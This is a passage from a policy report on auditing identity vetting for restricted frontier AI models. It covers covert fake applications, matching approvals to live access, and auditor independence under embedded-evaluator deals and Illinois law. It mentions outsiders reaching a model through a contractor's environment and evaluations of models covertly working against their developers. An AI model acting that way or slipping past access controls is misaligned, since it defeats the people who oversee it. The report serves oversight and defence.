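| 2007 | Applied to the NRC and one state regulator for two firms that existed only on paper | The NRC issued a licence in about four weeks; the investigators withdrew the other application when the examiner announced a visit |
| 2016 | Applied to three regulators for firms with empty rented premises | Two refusals and one licence |
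| 2022 | Set up shell companies and ordered material with forged licences | Two US vendors shipped category 3 quantities |

Kutz and colleagues recount that in the 2007 test, an NRC examiner found problems with the application and asked the firm to certify that it would return its machines to the company office between construction sites. The investigators had no office or construction site, but they certified this anyway and received their licence four days after their final correction. The NRC then suspended this kind of licensing until it had worked out what to change.

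By the time of GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), the NRC had told examiners to stop presuming good faith and to visit unknown applicants. GAO applied for licences using three premises that it left empty so that a careful visitor would notice. One regulator asked for business documents that the firm could not supply and could not verify the safety officer's work history, which GAO had invented. Another wanted to see the site ready for business before licensing the firm. The third accepted promises about buildings, staff and storage and issued the licence at the end of the visit.

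White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, pointed out in the agency's response that GAO had succeeded in only one case. One success in three attempts gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 91% for the success rate. The test showed that an applicant could get through, but it was too small to establish how often regulators made this mistake.

The 2022 test examined a later stage, the sale. Sellers of category 3 quantities of radioactive material could accept a copy of a buyer's licence without confirming it with the regulator. In 2007 and 2016, investigators had altered genuine licences and got sellers to agree to supply more than the regulator had approved. For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators forged the licences, paid for the material and refused the shipments on delivery. According to the NRC, the preparations began in 2020 and included five companies with websites,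 in four states.

One foreign vendor contacted a state regulator about a forged licence, though no rule required it to. The state alerted the FBI, and GAO abandoned the purchase. Site visits had improved decisions about who got a licence, but for 15 years sellers could still accept an altered or forged one. Trusted-access programs could have the same weakness if a cloud provider relied on an outdated copy of the AI company's approval list. Covert tests should therefore cover both the approval decision and the systems that act on it.

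### DNA orders and the permission that tests need

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a comparable test on companies that sell synthetic DNA. Esvelt reports in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments to recreate the 1918 flu virus* that his laboratory found it surprisingly easy to obtain material that should be very hard to get. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the researchers concluded that nearly all the screening practices in use in October 2023 had failed.

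The result helped show why an outsider should test the whole process. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), describes tests planned for 2024 and 2025 using customers with different attributes and orders with different levels of risk. EBRC consulted suppliers and law enforcement on the design. In a later submission, EBRC (2025) urged the US government to support such tests by "trusted third parties". GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in June 2026.

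Anyone running a covert test needs permission beforehand. GAO works for Congress and follows investigation standards set by the federal inspectors general. The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) reports that the FBI oversaw the MIT test. A private auditor who lies on an application without permission could be accused of fraud. In the United States, using a computer system without authorisation can also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act creates similar offences.

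Written consent from the AI company would remove much of this risk. It should cover the people involved, the systems, the dates and what testers may do after approval. It should also waive the clause in which customers warrant that their answers are true, since testers would deliberately break it.

But the AI company cannot consent for everyone. Persona would also have to agree to receive false applications, as would Amazon if the test used its Bedrock service. A company also cannot authorise anyone to forge a passport, which is a crime in most countries. Testers can avoid that problem by using their own genuine documents and inventing only the job or business. To test the checks with forged documents, they would need the police or the government that issues the real ones to take part. Lawyers would have to check the plan in each country, because registering a company with false details can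 also be an offence.

The agreement should also limit the danger of the test. GAO kept its purchases under the control of the shipper or vendor and dropped a test of customs checks when it couldn't guarantee that control. In a trusted-access test, the auditor could confirm that access works with one harmless request and then have the company revoke the access. A few people at the company should hold a sealed list of the invented applicants, so they can quickly explain the test if someone reports it to the police.

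### Matching approvals to live access

File reviews and covert applications test only how the program handles people who apply. To find users who never applied, the auditor compares three lists: the approvals, the accounts and keys that currently have access, and the accounts and keys that have used the restricted models. A computer can compare every record, so this test has no sampling error.

| Approved? | Access now? | Used? | Likely explanations |
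| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | No | The customer has not switched access on, or a fault has removed it |
| No | Yes | No | An old role or key, or a missing approval record |
| No | Yes | Yes | Unauthorised use, or an employee or contractor with permission recorded elsewhere |
| No | No | Yes | Access that has since ended, or a route that the access list leaves out |

An auditor would investigate the third row first. The fourth row also matters because it could reveal a case like the Mythos Preview incident, in which outsiders reached the model through a contractor's environment.

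The usage list must come from the systems that run the models. If OpenAI produced all three lists from its approvals database, the lists would agree even if the database were wrong. The auditor can test the logs by sending requests from a few known accounts through each route and checking that every request appears. Brundage and colleagues note that AI companies keep many versions of their models, including previews and versions for particular customers. The logs must cover all of them, or the auditor might miss a copy with weaker protection than the best-known model.

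A clean match holds only for the day the lists were drawn. Gomez and colleagues note that more frequent audits keep results relevant but make more work for development and safety teams. This comparison is a good candidate for monthly or even daily repetition because the company can automate most of it, and the auditor can check the software and the unexplained cases.

### Timing revocations

To measure how quickly access ends, the auditor needs four times: when the reason arose, when the company learned of it, when it decided to act and when the last route of access stopped working. Suppose an engineer leaves a Red customer at 5 p.m. on 1 March. The customer tells OpenAI at 9 a.m. on 4 March, OpenAI decides to remove her at 3 p.m., and her access stops ten minutes later. She kept access for more than 70 hours after leaving, though OpenAI could report just over six by counting from when the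 customer told it.

The auditor should report the typical and longest delays in revoking access separately, because a single account that stayed open for months may not be apparent from an average. If the limit is one business day and 59 randomly chosen revocations all met it, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of revocations were late.

A list of completed revocations contains only the cases that someone noticed. To find the others, the auditor must start with evidence of a reason to revoke access, such as a customer's list of departed employees, and check whether each person still has access. If someone does, the delay hasn't ended, and the auditor should record it as "at least" the time so far. Leaving these cases out would make the company look faster at revoking access than it is.

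An auditor can use test accounts to measure how long access lasts after a revocation request. The auditor opens a session, creates an API key and, where relevant, sets up access through a cloud provider, then asks the company to revoke the account. The auditor then sends a harmless request through each route every minute until it stops working. Each route is tested separately because a company might block new logins immediately but leave an existing session or key working.

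### Comparing refusal rates

The auditor needs a separate sample of refused files to find false refusals, where the company turned away people who met its rules. The auditor can apply the same arithmetic to these files as to approved ones, again with separate samples for each tier and region. Comparing refusal rates between groups can then show where to look more closely.

Raw rates can mislead because applicants differ. This example uses invented numbers for 1,000 applicants from each of two regions. "Strong evidence" means a credential that the reviewer can confirm independently.

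| | Region A | Region B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong evidence: refused ÷ applied | 40 ÷ 400 (10%) | 64 ÷ 800 (8%) |
| Weak evidence: refused ÷ applied | 240 ÷ 600 (40%) | 70 ÷ 200 (35%) |
| All applicants refused | 28.0% | 13.4% |

Region A's applicants are refused about twice as often as Region B's, but a smaller share of them have strong evidence. To allow for this, the auditor can calculate what each region's refusal rate would be if 60% of its applicants had strong evidence, which is the share across both regions combined. Region A's rate would then be 22.0% and Region B's 18.8%. This reduces the gap from 14.6 percentage points to 3.2, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 6.9, so the remaining difference could be due to chance.

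This adjustment could also hide unfairness. If the company counts only certificates that are cheap and common in Region B as strong evidence, the rule puts Region A's applicants at a disadvantage. That disadvantage would appear in the adjusted figures as a legitimate difference between applicants. An auditor should therefore publish the gap both before and after adjustment, and ask whether each requirement helps to identify trustworthy users.

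Matched applications are a more direct test. Two testers would submit equivalent evidence and differ only in region, and the auditor would check whether reviewers treated them alike. The auditor would need the same permission as for any other covert test, and enough pairs to rule out chance. The test works only for groups that the company has no good reason to treat differently, and regions may not always qualify because their laws may affect the risk of diversion.

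### Paperwork and predictable tests

Critics argue that audits reward paperwork over security, and GAO's 2016 results give the criticism some support. The regulator that licensed the fictitious firm used a longer, more detailed application form than the other two, and the NRC's latest review had rated that regulator satisfactory in every area. One of the two regulators that refused had recently been under heightened oversight, partly because of problems with its licensing staff. The other had a good record, so these three cases do not prove that such reviews are useless, but they do show that a regulator can pass one and still accept an impostor's claims without verifying them.

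Brundage and colleagues also warn against audits becoming a "checkbox exercise". The best protection is to give outcomes more weight than paperwork. An approved impostor or a former employee's working key should count for far more than a missing signature, and a thousand complete files should not offset it. But the company still needs good records. Without them, nobody could tell whether the Daybreak Blue members who lost access in August had qualified in the first place.

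A second objection is that companies will adjust their checks to catch known tests. Some of this is desirable. After GAO's 2007 test, the NRC made site visits routine for unknown applicants, and those visits helped stop two of GAO's three invented firms in 2016. It becomes a problem when a company learns to recognise the testers instead of the weakness they exploited, perhaps because the testers' invented firms all registered their websites in the same week. The company could then block the next test without stopping any more real impostors.

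Auditors can make it harder for a company to tune its checks to the test by publishing the rules they test against but keeping the invented identities secret, and by changing some of their methods each year. Suppose 15 applications repeat last year's methods and 15 use new ones, and the company approves three applications, all from the new group. That would be a reason to suspect tuning. But even if the company were equally likely to approve either kind of application, three approvals would all fall in the new group about one time in nine. The auditor would need a larger test, or the same pattern in another year, to be confident.

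A company could also apply stricter checks during a test it knew about and relax them afterwards. It would probably turn away more legitimate applicants during the test, so a temporary rise in refusals would be a warning sign. Better still, the company could consent to tests at any time over the following year without being told the dates.

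## Who could carry out the audit

An audit of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's attack-testing tier, would need people who can recognise a forged passport, people who can choose a sample of files to check, and people who can find an API key that still works after its owner has left. Few organisations employ all of them. The auditor must also be able to get the company's records, report unfavourable findings, and safely hold passport scans and lists of who is testing which systems.

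### Seven kinds of auditor

The table gives a rough judgement of each candidate, assuming its present staff and legal powers.

| Candidate | Skill in identity systems | Power to obtain records | Independence from the company | Ability to hold sensitive data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting or assurance firm | Good on logins, limited on forged documents | By contract | Fair: the company pays, but professional rules apply | Strong |
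| Identity-certification body | Strong | By contract, usually with the vendor | Fair: the vendor usually pays | Strong for personal data |
| AI evaluation group | Weak | By agreement | Varies | Used to model secrets, less to passports |
| CAISI or UK AI Security Institute | Some, partly through sister teams | By voluntary agreement | Strong commercially, weaker politically | Strong |
| Inspector general | Moderate | Subpoena, within government programs | Strong | Strong |
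| Data protection authority | Moderate | Legal powers over personal data | Strong | Strong for personal data |
| Company's internal audit | Depends on hiring | Widest in practice | Weak | Strong, because the data never leaves |

Accounting firms are the closest to being ready for this work. They already write SOC 2 reports, so they know how to sample approvals and check whether former employees can still log in. Professional rules require them to be independent of clients whose controls they examine, and limit the other business they can do with those clients. But few accountants have tested whether a mask can fool a liveness check, so the firms would need to hire people with that experience.

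Bodies that certify identity services know how to test Persona's part of the process, but their criteria do not cover eligibility. A certifier that had already approved Persona would be reviewing its own judgement, so the audit should use a different certifier.

AI evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research understand what an impostor could do with the models and have worked with AI companies' confidential material, but vetting is outside their usual work. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments concentrated on models and seldom covered controls on the platforms around them.

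The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, which wrote the identity guidelines, so it could draw on its colleagues' expertise. Neither CAISI nor its British counterpart can generally compel a company to open its files. Anthropic reviews candidates for its top tier together with the US government, so CAISI would be auditing decisions in which its own government took part. The British institute is more independent of those decisions, but an American company might hesitate to show a foreign government which US agencies are its customers.

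Inspectors general and data protection authorities have legal powers to investigate, but each could cover only part of the audit. An American inspector general can subpoena documents, but normally oversees the programs of one federal agency. One could examine the government's part in approving Anthropic's applicants, much as GSA's Inspector General examined Login.gov, but not OpenAI's decision about a private testing firm. A European data protection authority can order a company to hand over information and enter its premises. It could find that OpenAI broke the law by letting software refuse a researcher, but would have little reason to investigate the approval of a front company.

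### The case for internal audit

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board instead of the managers they examine. Gomez and colleagues, whose 2025 paper sets out how frontier AI companies could build such a team, are right that it would be useful. It has some particular advantages for auditing vetting. Internal auditors could read suspicious prompts before a 30-day retention period ended and watch approvals during the week of a model launch, and passport scans would not have to leave the company. After the Daybreak Blue removals in August, they could have re-examined the affected accounts within days, while an outside firm would still have been negotiating a confidentiality agreement.

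The company sets its internal auditors' budget, decides their careers and controls what the public hears. Reporting to the board protects the auditors from the manager of the access program, but not from interests that the board and the manager share. For example, if the board learned of a batch of false approvals a month before a launch, it would have much the same reasons as the manager to keep quiet.

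OpenAI might partly shield internal auditors from commercial pressure by having them report to its Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes as an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Outsiders would still have to take the auditors' results on trust.

Internal audits are most useful as evidence for an outside auditor. For example, internal auditors might compare approvals with live access every month. An outside auditor could then repeat the comparison for two months of the year, chosen without warning, and rely on the internal results for the other ten if the results matched.

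### What the four AI Assurance Levels would mean for vetting

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much a reader can rely on them. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks and largely trust what the company tells them. At the highest, they check continuously and assume that the company may be trying to cheat.

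The abbreviation can be confusing here because NIST also uses AAL, for "authenticator assurance level", to grade the strength of a login. A program with logins at NIST's AAL3 could have had only an AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the clash in a footnote.

They designed the levels for whole companies. The durations and costs below are theirs, and they call the costs very uncertain. The other two columns apply their descriptions of the levels to a verification pipeline.

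| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor would do | What the auditor could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Read the rules, interview the program's managers and try a few accounts | Reviewers who ignore the rules; accounts the company doesn't mention |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Draw files from system records, repeat a sample of decisions, confirm Persona's live settings and read incident records | Errors in groups outside the sample; deliberate concealment |
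| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Match approvals to live access continuously, and examine exceptions, contractors and cloud routes at will | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Use logs that would reveal tampering, and send separately chosen teams on unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

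The Mythos Preview incident shows how much the assurance level matters. An AAL-1 auditor would almost certainly have missed the outsiders, because the auditor would have known about the contractor's environment they were using only if Anthropic had mentioned it. At AAL-2, the result would have depended on whether the auditor included contractors in the sample. An AAL-3 auditor would have had that environment in scope from the start. AAL-4 would have been necessary only if Anthropic had been hiding the access.

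Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. For the upper tiers of a trusted-access program, AAL-1 is too weak, since its auditors cannot find gaps between the written rules and actual practice. AAL-2 would be a sensible target, with AAL-3's continuous matching added because software can do most of the matching. AAL-4 seems excessive. Its designers intend it for uses such as verifying a US-China safety agreement, and think it might be ready in late 2027 if investment begins soon.

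Some of the proposal's many contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could do such audits, so their support for more auditing should be given slightly less weight. Their warning about narrow audits runs against that interest, which probably makes it more useful. They describe an "abstraction error", in which auditors are right about the part they examined but wrong about the company, for example when its API is well protected but its model weights are not. Even a flawless approvals list for Daybreak would offer little protection if someone copied the weights of GPT-6 Cyber, since the thief could use the model without applying for access. A report on the vetting should therefore state that it assumes the weights are secure, and name whoever has checked that they are.

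### What the embedded evaluators will examine

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give them similar access. These "embedded evaluators" would have access comparable to an employee's, which could in principle include the records of every trusted-access application. But none of the published scopes mentions identity checks or access decisions.

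| Evaluator and company | Published scope | Nearest it comes to vetting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Records of internal use, examined for the models' behaviour |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Analysing models' internals during training, to debug and align them | Nothing |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; perhaps a later study of monitoring | The monitoring study, whose scope is unsettled |
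| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Safety documents, if they rely on vetting as a safeguard |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing alignment and testing model safeguards | "Model safeguards", if Anthropic counts vetting as one |

The omission follows from how OpenAI defines third-party assessments. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes them as evaluations "conducted on frontier models", which leaves out checks on who gets to use the models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter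 writer thezvi notes more broadly that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can verify that a company "is keeping its safety commitments." Anthropic could include its vetting rules in that part of Accenture's work. It could also appoint an identity specialist alongside Accenture, because the deal is non-exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

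Transluce has published its terms in some detail, and an auditor of vetting could borrow several of them. Its staff get six weeks from early December. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected the conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the dispute to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted findings. OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is reasonable for people who will handle passport scans.

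Other terms would work badly for an audit of vetting. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to and may withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Almost any record about a Daybreak Red customer could count as a security risk, and OpenAI might not choose the employee who overrides rejections, whom the auditor most needs to meet. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused.

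Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he offered, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. Three safety researchers also called the announcement a retreat, according to thezvi, who writes that OpenAI had recently fired them, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during outside safety work. The researchers may well have a grievance, and the dismissals may have been justified. But application reviewers who know of the case could be wary of talking to an auditor, so an audit agreement should state in writing what they may disclose without risking their jobs.

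Time is another limit. At an hour per file, one person would need about seven and a half weeks to read the 299 files that could rule out an error rate of 1%, which is longer than Transluce's whole pilot. Researchers from METR and another non-profit had six days on site for the investigation after the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

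### Who pays, and what else they sell

On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator. The evaluator should do no other significant business with them and accept no payment or reward "contingent on the evaluator's findings".

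The letter does not rule out a flat fee from the company being audited, which is how companies usually pay accounting firms and how Anthropic will pay Accenture. A flat fee removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but the auditor will still want the company to hire it again next year. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the company to pay at AAL-3, and they want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. For trusted access, each company with a program could pay into a common fund, whose trustees would choose an auditor for a fixed term that the company could not cut short.

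An auditor that charges no fee can still depend on the company it audits. Transluce accepts no fee from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs, and METR says that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Both still need the companies' permission to do their work. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, and any group in that position could lose future work by writing a harsh report. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, cannot deal with the use of future access to influence an evaluator.

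AEF-1 has a fault that is easier to fix. One checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor, so someone who left last month, or who has a job offer, can answer no. Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosure that one evaluator on an assessment of Anthropic had been discussing a job there. The checklist question would not have required METR to disclose this. He compares AEF-1 with the scientific journal PNAS, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Excluding everyone with a tie that recent might leave too few qualified AI evaluators, though probably enough accountants. Banning job discussions during an audit and for a year afterwards would be a small burden in either profession.

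Ties to a competitor can also matter. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The same tie would be more serious in an audit of vetting, because the auditor would see a list of OpenAI's security customers, which would be valuable to Anthropic's sales staff.

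Accenture has the clearest conflict of interest under the letter's conditions. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture employees. The two companies also launched Cyber.AI, a security platform that Accenture promotes on its website. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts the business group with the letter's call for evaluators without other significant commercial business.

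Accenture could answer that it is too large to depend on one partner. It reports annual revenue of about $70 billion, and each company's planned investment of at least $1 billion over five years comes to roughly $200 million a year, or 0.3% of that revenue. It also has a similar partnership with OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so it doesn't rely on Anthropic's success alone. This answer is fair for Accenture as a whole, but less so for the executives who sell Claude to its clients and would have to explain a damaging report on Anthropic. The OpenAI partnership also gives Accenture a commercial interest in two of the companies it might evaluate. None of this shows that Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work, would bias its findings. But if Anthropic ever extended the work to its vetting, readers would have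 good reason to want a second auditor without such ties.

### Auditors who are also customers

Many of the people best qualified to test a trusted-access program already use one. A penetration-testing firm that can imitate a determined attacker is the kind of firm that would apply for Daybreak Red. The security practices of the large accounting firms might also apply, and Accenture's security staff might want access for their own work.

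Such a firm would have a stake in the result. OpenAI can suspend access at its discretion, so the firm might fear that embarrassing the company would lead to losing a tool its business relies on. The firm might also be reluctant to report that a rule was too lax if it had qualified under that rule. It would also learn about its competitors' clients, staff and methods from the files.

Excluding every customer would be the cleanest solution, but it could leave only testers who don't know the program or weren't good enough to get in. Bak-Coleman notes a compromise that the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology use when writing guidelines. An expert with ties to a company selling a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Customers could likewise help design the tests, while people without access read the files and judge the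 results.

If a customer has to carry out a test itself, the audit agreement could prevent the AI company from withdrawing that customer's access until a year after the report, unless the lead auditor confirmed that the customer had misused the model. Someone else would have to examine the customer's own application.

### A combined audit

No candidate has all the skills, so a team with one lead auditor is the most practical option. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement at AAL-2, with specialist subcontractors where necessary and a lead who takes responsibility for the whole audit. For an audit of vetting, an accounting or assurance firm should probably lead, because such firms routinely sample records and defend their opinions.

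The example below estimates the cost of one year's audit of a program with 100 Red approvals and many more Blue ones. The workloads are invented.

| Work | Who would do it | Working days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read all 100 Red files and confirm key facts with outside sources | Assurance firm | 100 |
| Read 258 Blue files, 86 from each of three regions | Assurance firm | 32 |
| Test Persona's document and face checks with OpenAI's actual settings | Identity certifier | 40 |
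| Prepare and submit 30 invented applications | Security testers | 90 |
| Match approvals to live access and time revocations | Security testers | 30 |
| Plan the audit, examine the handovers and write the report | Assurance firm, as lead | 60 |

The total is 352 days, or $880,000 at an assumed $2,500 a day. That is close to the AAL-2 estimate of $1 million or more, but partly by coincidence, because Brundage and colleagues were estimating the cost of much broader audits. The invented applications take a quarter of the time, so a company with a small program might run them every other year. For Anthropic, $1 million would be 0.5% of the $200 million a year it expects to invest in building evaluation capacity.

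The lead should trace individual applicants through each handover and sign a single opinion on the whole pipeline. If each specialist signed off only on their own part, nobody would be responsible for finding a fault between Persona's checks and OpenAI's approvals. A fault of that kind may be what went wrong with Daybreak Blue in August.

Even a well-run team would have only the powers the companies gave it. OpenAI could agree to open its own files, but Persona, Amazon and the customers could each refuse to open theirs. The team also couldn't make OpenAI fix problems found in the audit.

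### A single public inspectorate

If a law gave it the power, a public inspectorate could demand records from all of these AI companies and order them to fix problems. Its inspectors would not depend on the companies for fees or future audit work. It could also catch cases that an auditor of a single company would miss, such as Anthropic approving a front company that OpenAI had rejected a week earlier.

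A single inspectorate's costs are harder to estimate, because it would need permanent staff with the skills that a combined team hires for a few months. A legislature would have to create it, and its power would mostly stop at the border, while applicants come from many countries. Being independent of AI companies would not make it independent of the government, which uses these models and helps choose who gets some of them. Its mistakes would also affect every program at once. The NRC had legal authority over radioactive materials and no commercial reason to be lenient, yet it licensed GAO's fictitious firm in 2007.

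A commentary in Fortune (2026) favours private verifiers under public rules and praises the proposed FRONTIER Act for creating a market for them outside the AI companies. Competition might bring in skilled people faster than a government could hire them, but it could also reward the auditors who are easiest on their clients. To counter this, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. It would be modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

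That body seems better suited to trusted access than a full inspectorate, if it also had a legal right to records held by vendors and cloud providers. It would need far fewer staff and would supply most of what the combined team lacks. Until it exists, OpenAI and Anthropic could commission the combined audit themselves and write the missing permissions into their contracts with Persona, Amazon and their upper-tier customers.

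## What laws and agreements require, and the government's part in choosing recipients

No law or agreement adopted by late 2026 expressly requires an audit of identity checks or access decisions. The closest is an Illinois law that requires annual outside audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and those audits could extend to vetting. The US government has started helping to choose who gets the strongest models, and it keeps its criteria secret, so an auditor with full access to a company might still be unable to judge some of the company's decisions.

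### The Illinois audit requirement

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor each year. The state House passed the bill 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. California and New York had already imposed transparency and reporting duties on such companies, but not an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

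A company is covered if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly qualify.

The auditor checks compliance with the part of the Act that requires each developer to publish a safety framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. The Act does not mention identity checks or trusted users, so it covers them only where a developer has made commitments about them in its framework. If OpenAI's framework said that only organisations meeting written criteria could use GPT-6 Cyber, the auditor could ask for the Daybreak Red files and would have to report any material departure from those criteria. Without such a commitment, the auditor would have no clear reason to examine those files. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework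 mentions trust-based access, but OpenAI can revise it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

The definition of catastrophic risk is a bigger obstacle for cybersecurity programs. It covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, but only if the model does one of a few listed things. Giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon is on the list. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so the law would fit a trusted-access program for biology much better than one for cybersecurity. If an impostor got into Daybreak Red and personally directed each step of an attack on a power grid, the attack would apparently fall outside the definition. OpenAI could then argue that the vetting meant to stop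 that impostor is not part of its legally required framework. The attack might be covered if the impostor gave an AI agent one instruction and left it running.

The auditor must be competent, which includes having worked with experts in frontier model safety. The Act does not require expertise in identity documents or account controls, so a company could lawfully hire a team that cannot recognise a forged passport. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. If Anthropic still holds its 2025 investment in Goodfire, it could not hire Goodfire for this audit. It is less clear whether Anthropic could hire Accenture, because the Act does not define "financial interest" and their large commercial partnership is different from owning shares.

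The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes, which would suit files containing passport scans. But the Act places no express duty on vendors or cloud providers, so Persona and Amazon could still refuse the auditor access to their records.

Employees could also alert the auditor or the state to problems. The Act protects "covered employees" who report violations, but it defines them as people responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone who reviews Daybreak applications might not qualify. LegiScan's summary mentions a separate change to the state's general whistleblower law, which may protect that reviewer.

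Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state attorney general and the emergency management agency. Both can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact material on the broad grounds of trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow.

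Only the attorney general can sue, and penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderate-assurance audit would cost about $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit might save as much as it paid in penalties, though the bad publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine.

The Act's separate duty to report critical safety incidents would rarely reveal a vetting failure. Unauthorised access counts only if it involves the model's weights and causes death or injury. The outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment are not known to have taken the weights or hurt anyone, so Anthropic would not have had to report their access under this duty.

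### Other state laws, the EU and the White House accord

The table compares the Illinois law with the other main instruments.

| Instrument | Who it covers | What it has someone examine | Who may examine it | Who sees the result | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Largest developers | Compliance with the Act and the company's framework, yearly from 2028 | Independent auditor hired by the company | The public and state officials, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
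| California SB 53 | Largest developers | Nothing fixed; the company describes its use of outside assessors | Assessors the company chooses | The public, in summaries | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Largest developers | As in California | As in California | As in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Compliance and systemic risks, when the EU's AI Office decides to look | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
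| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Whether "controls, monitoring, and detection" work | An independent auditor or evaluator | A committee of the company's board | None |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as borrowing many of its core duties from the California and New York laws. The definitions and thresholds also match closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the gap for cyberattacks directed by people probably exists in all three states. The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear way yet to verify that a developer follows its own framework. A company that broke a vetting promise in its framework could face a penalty in either state, but officials might never find out.

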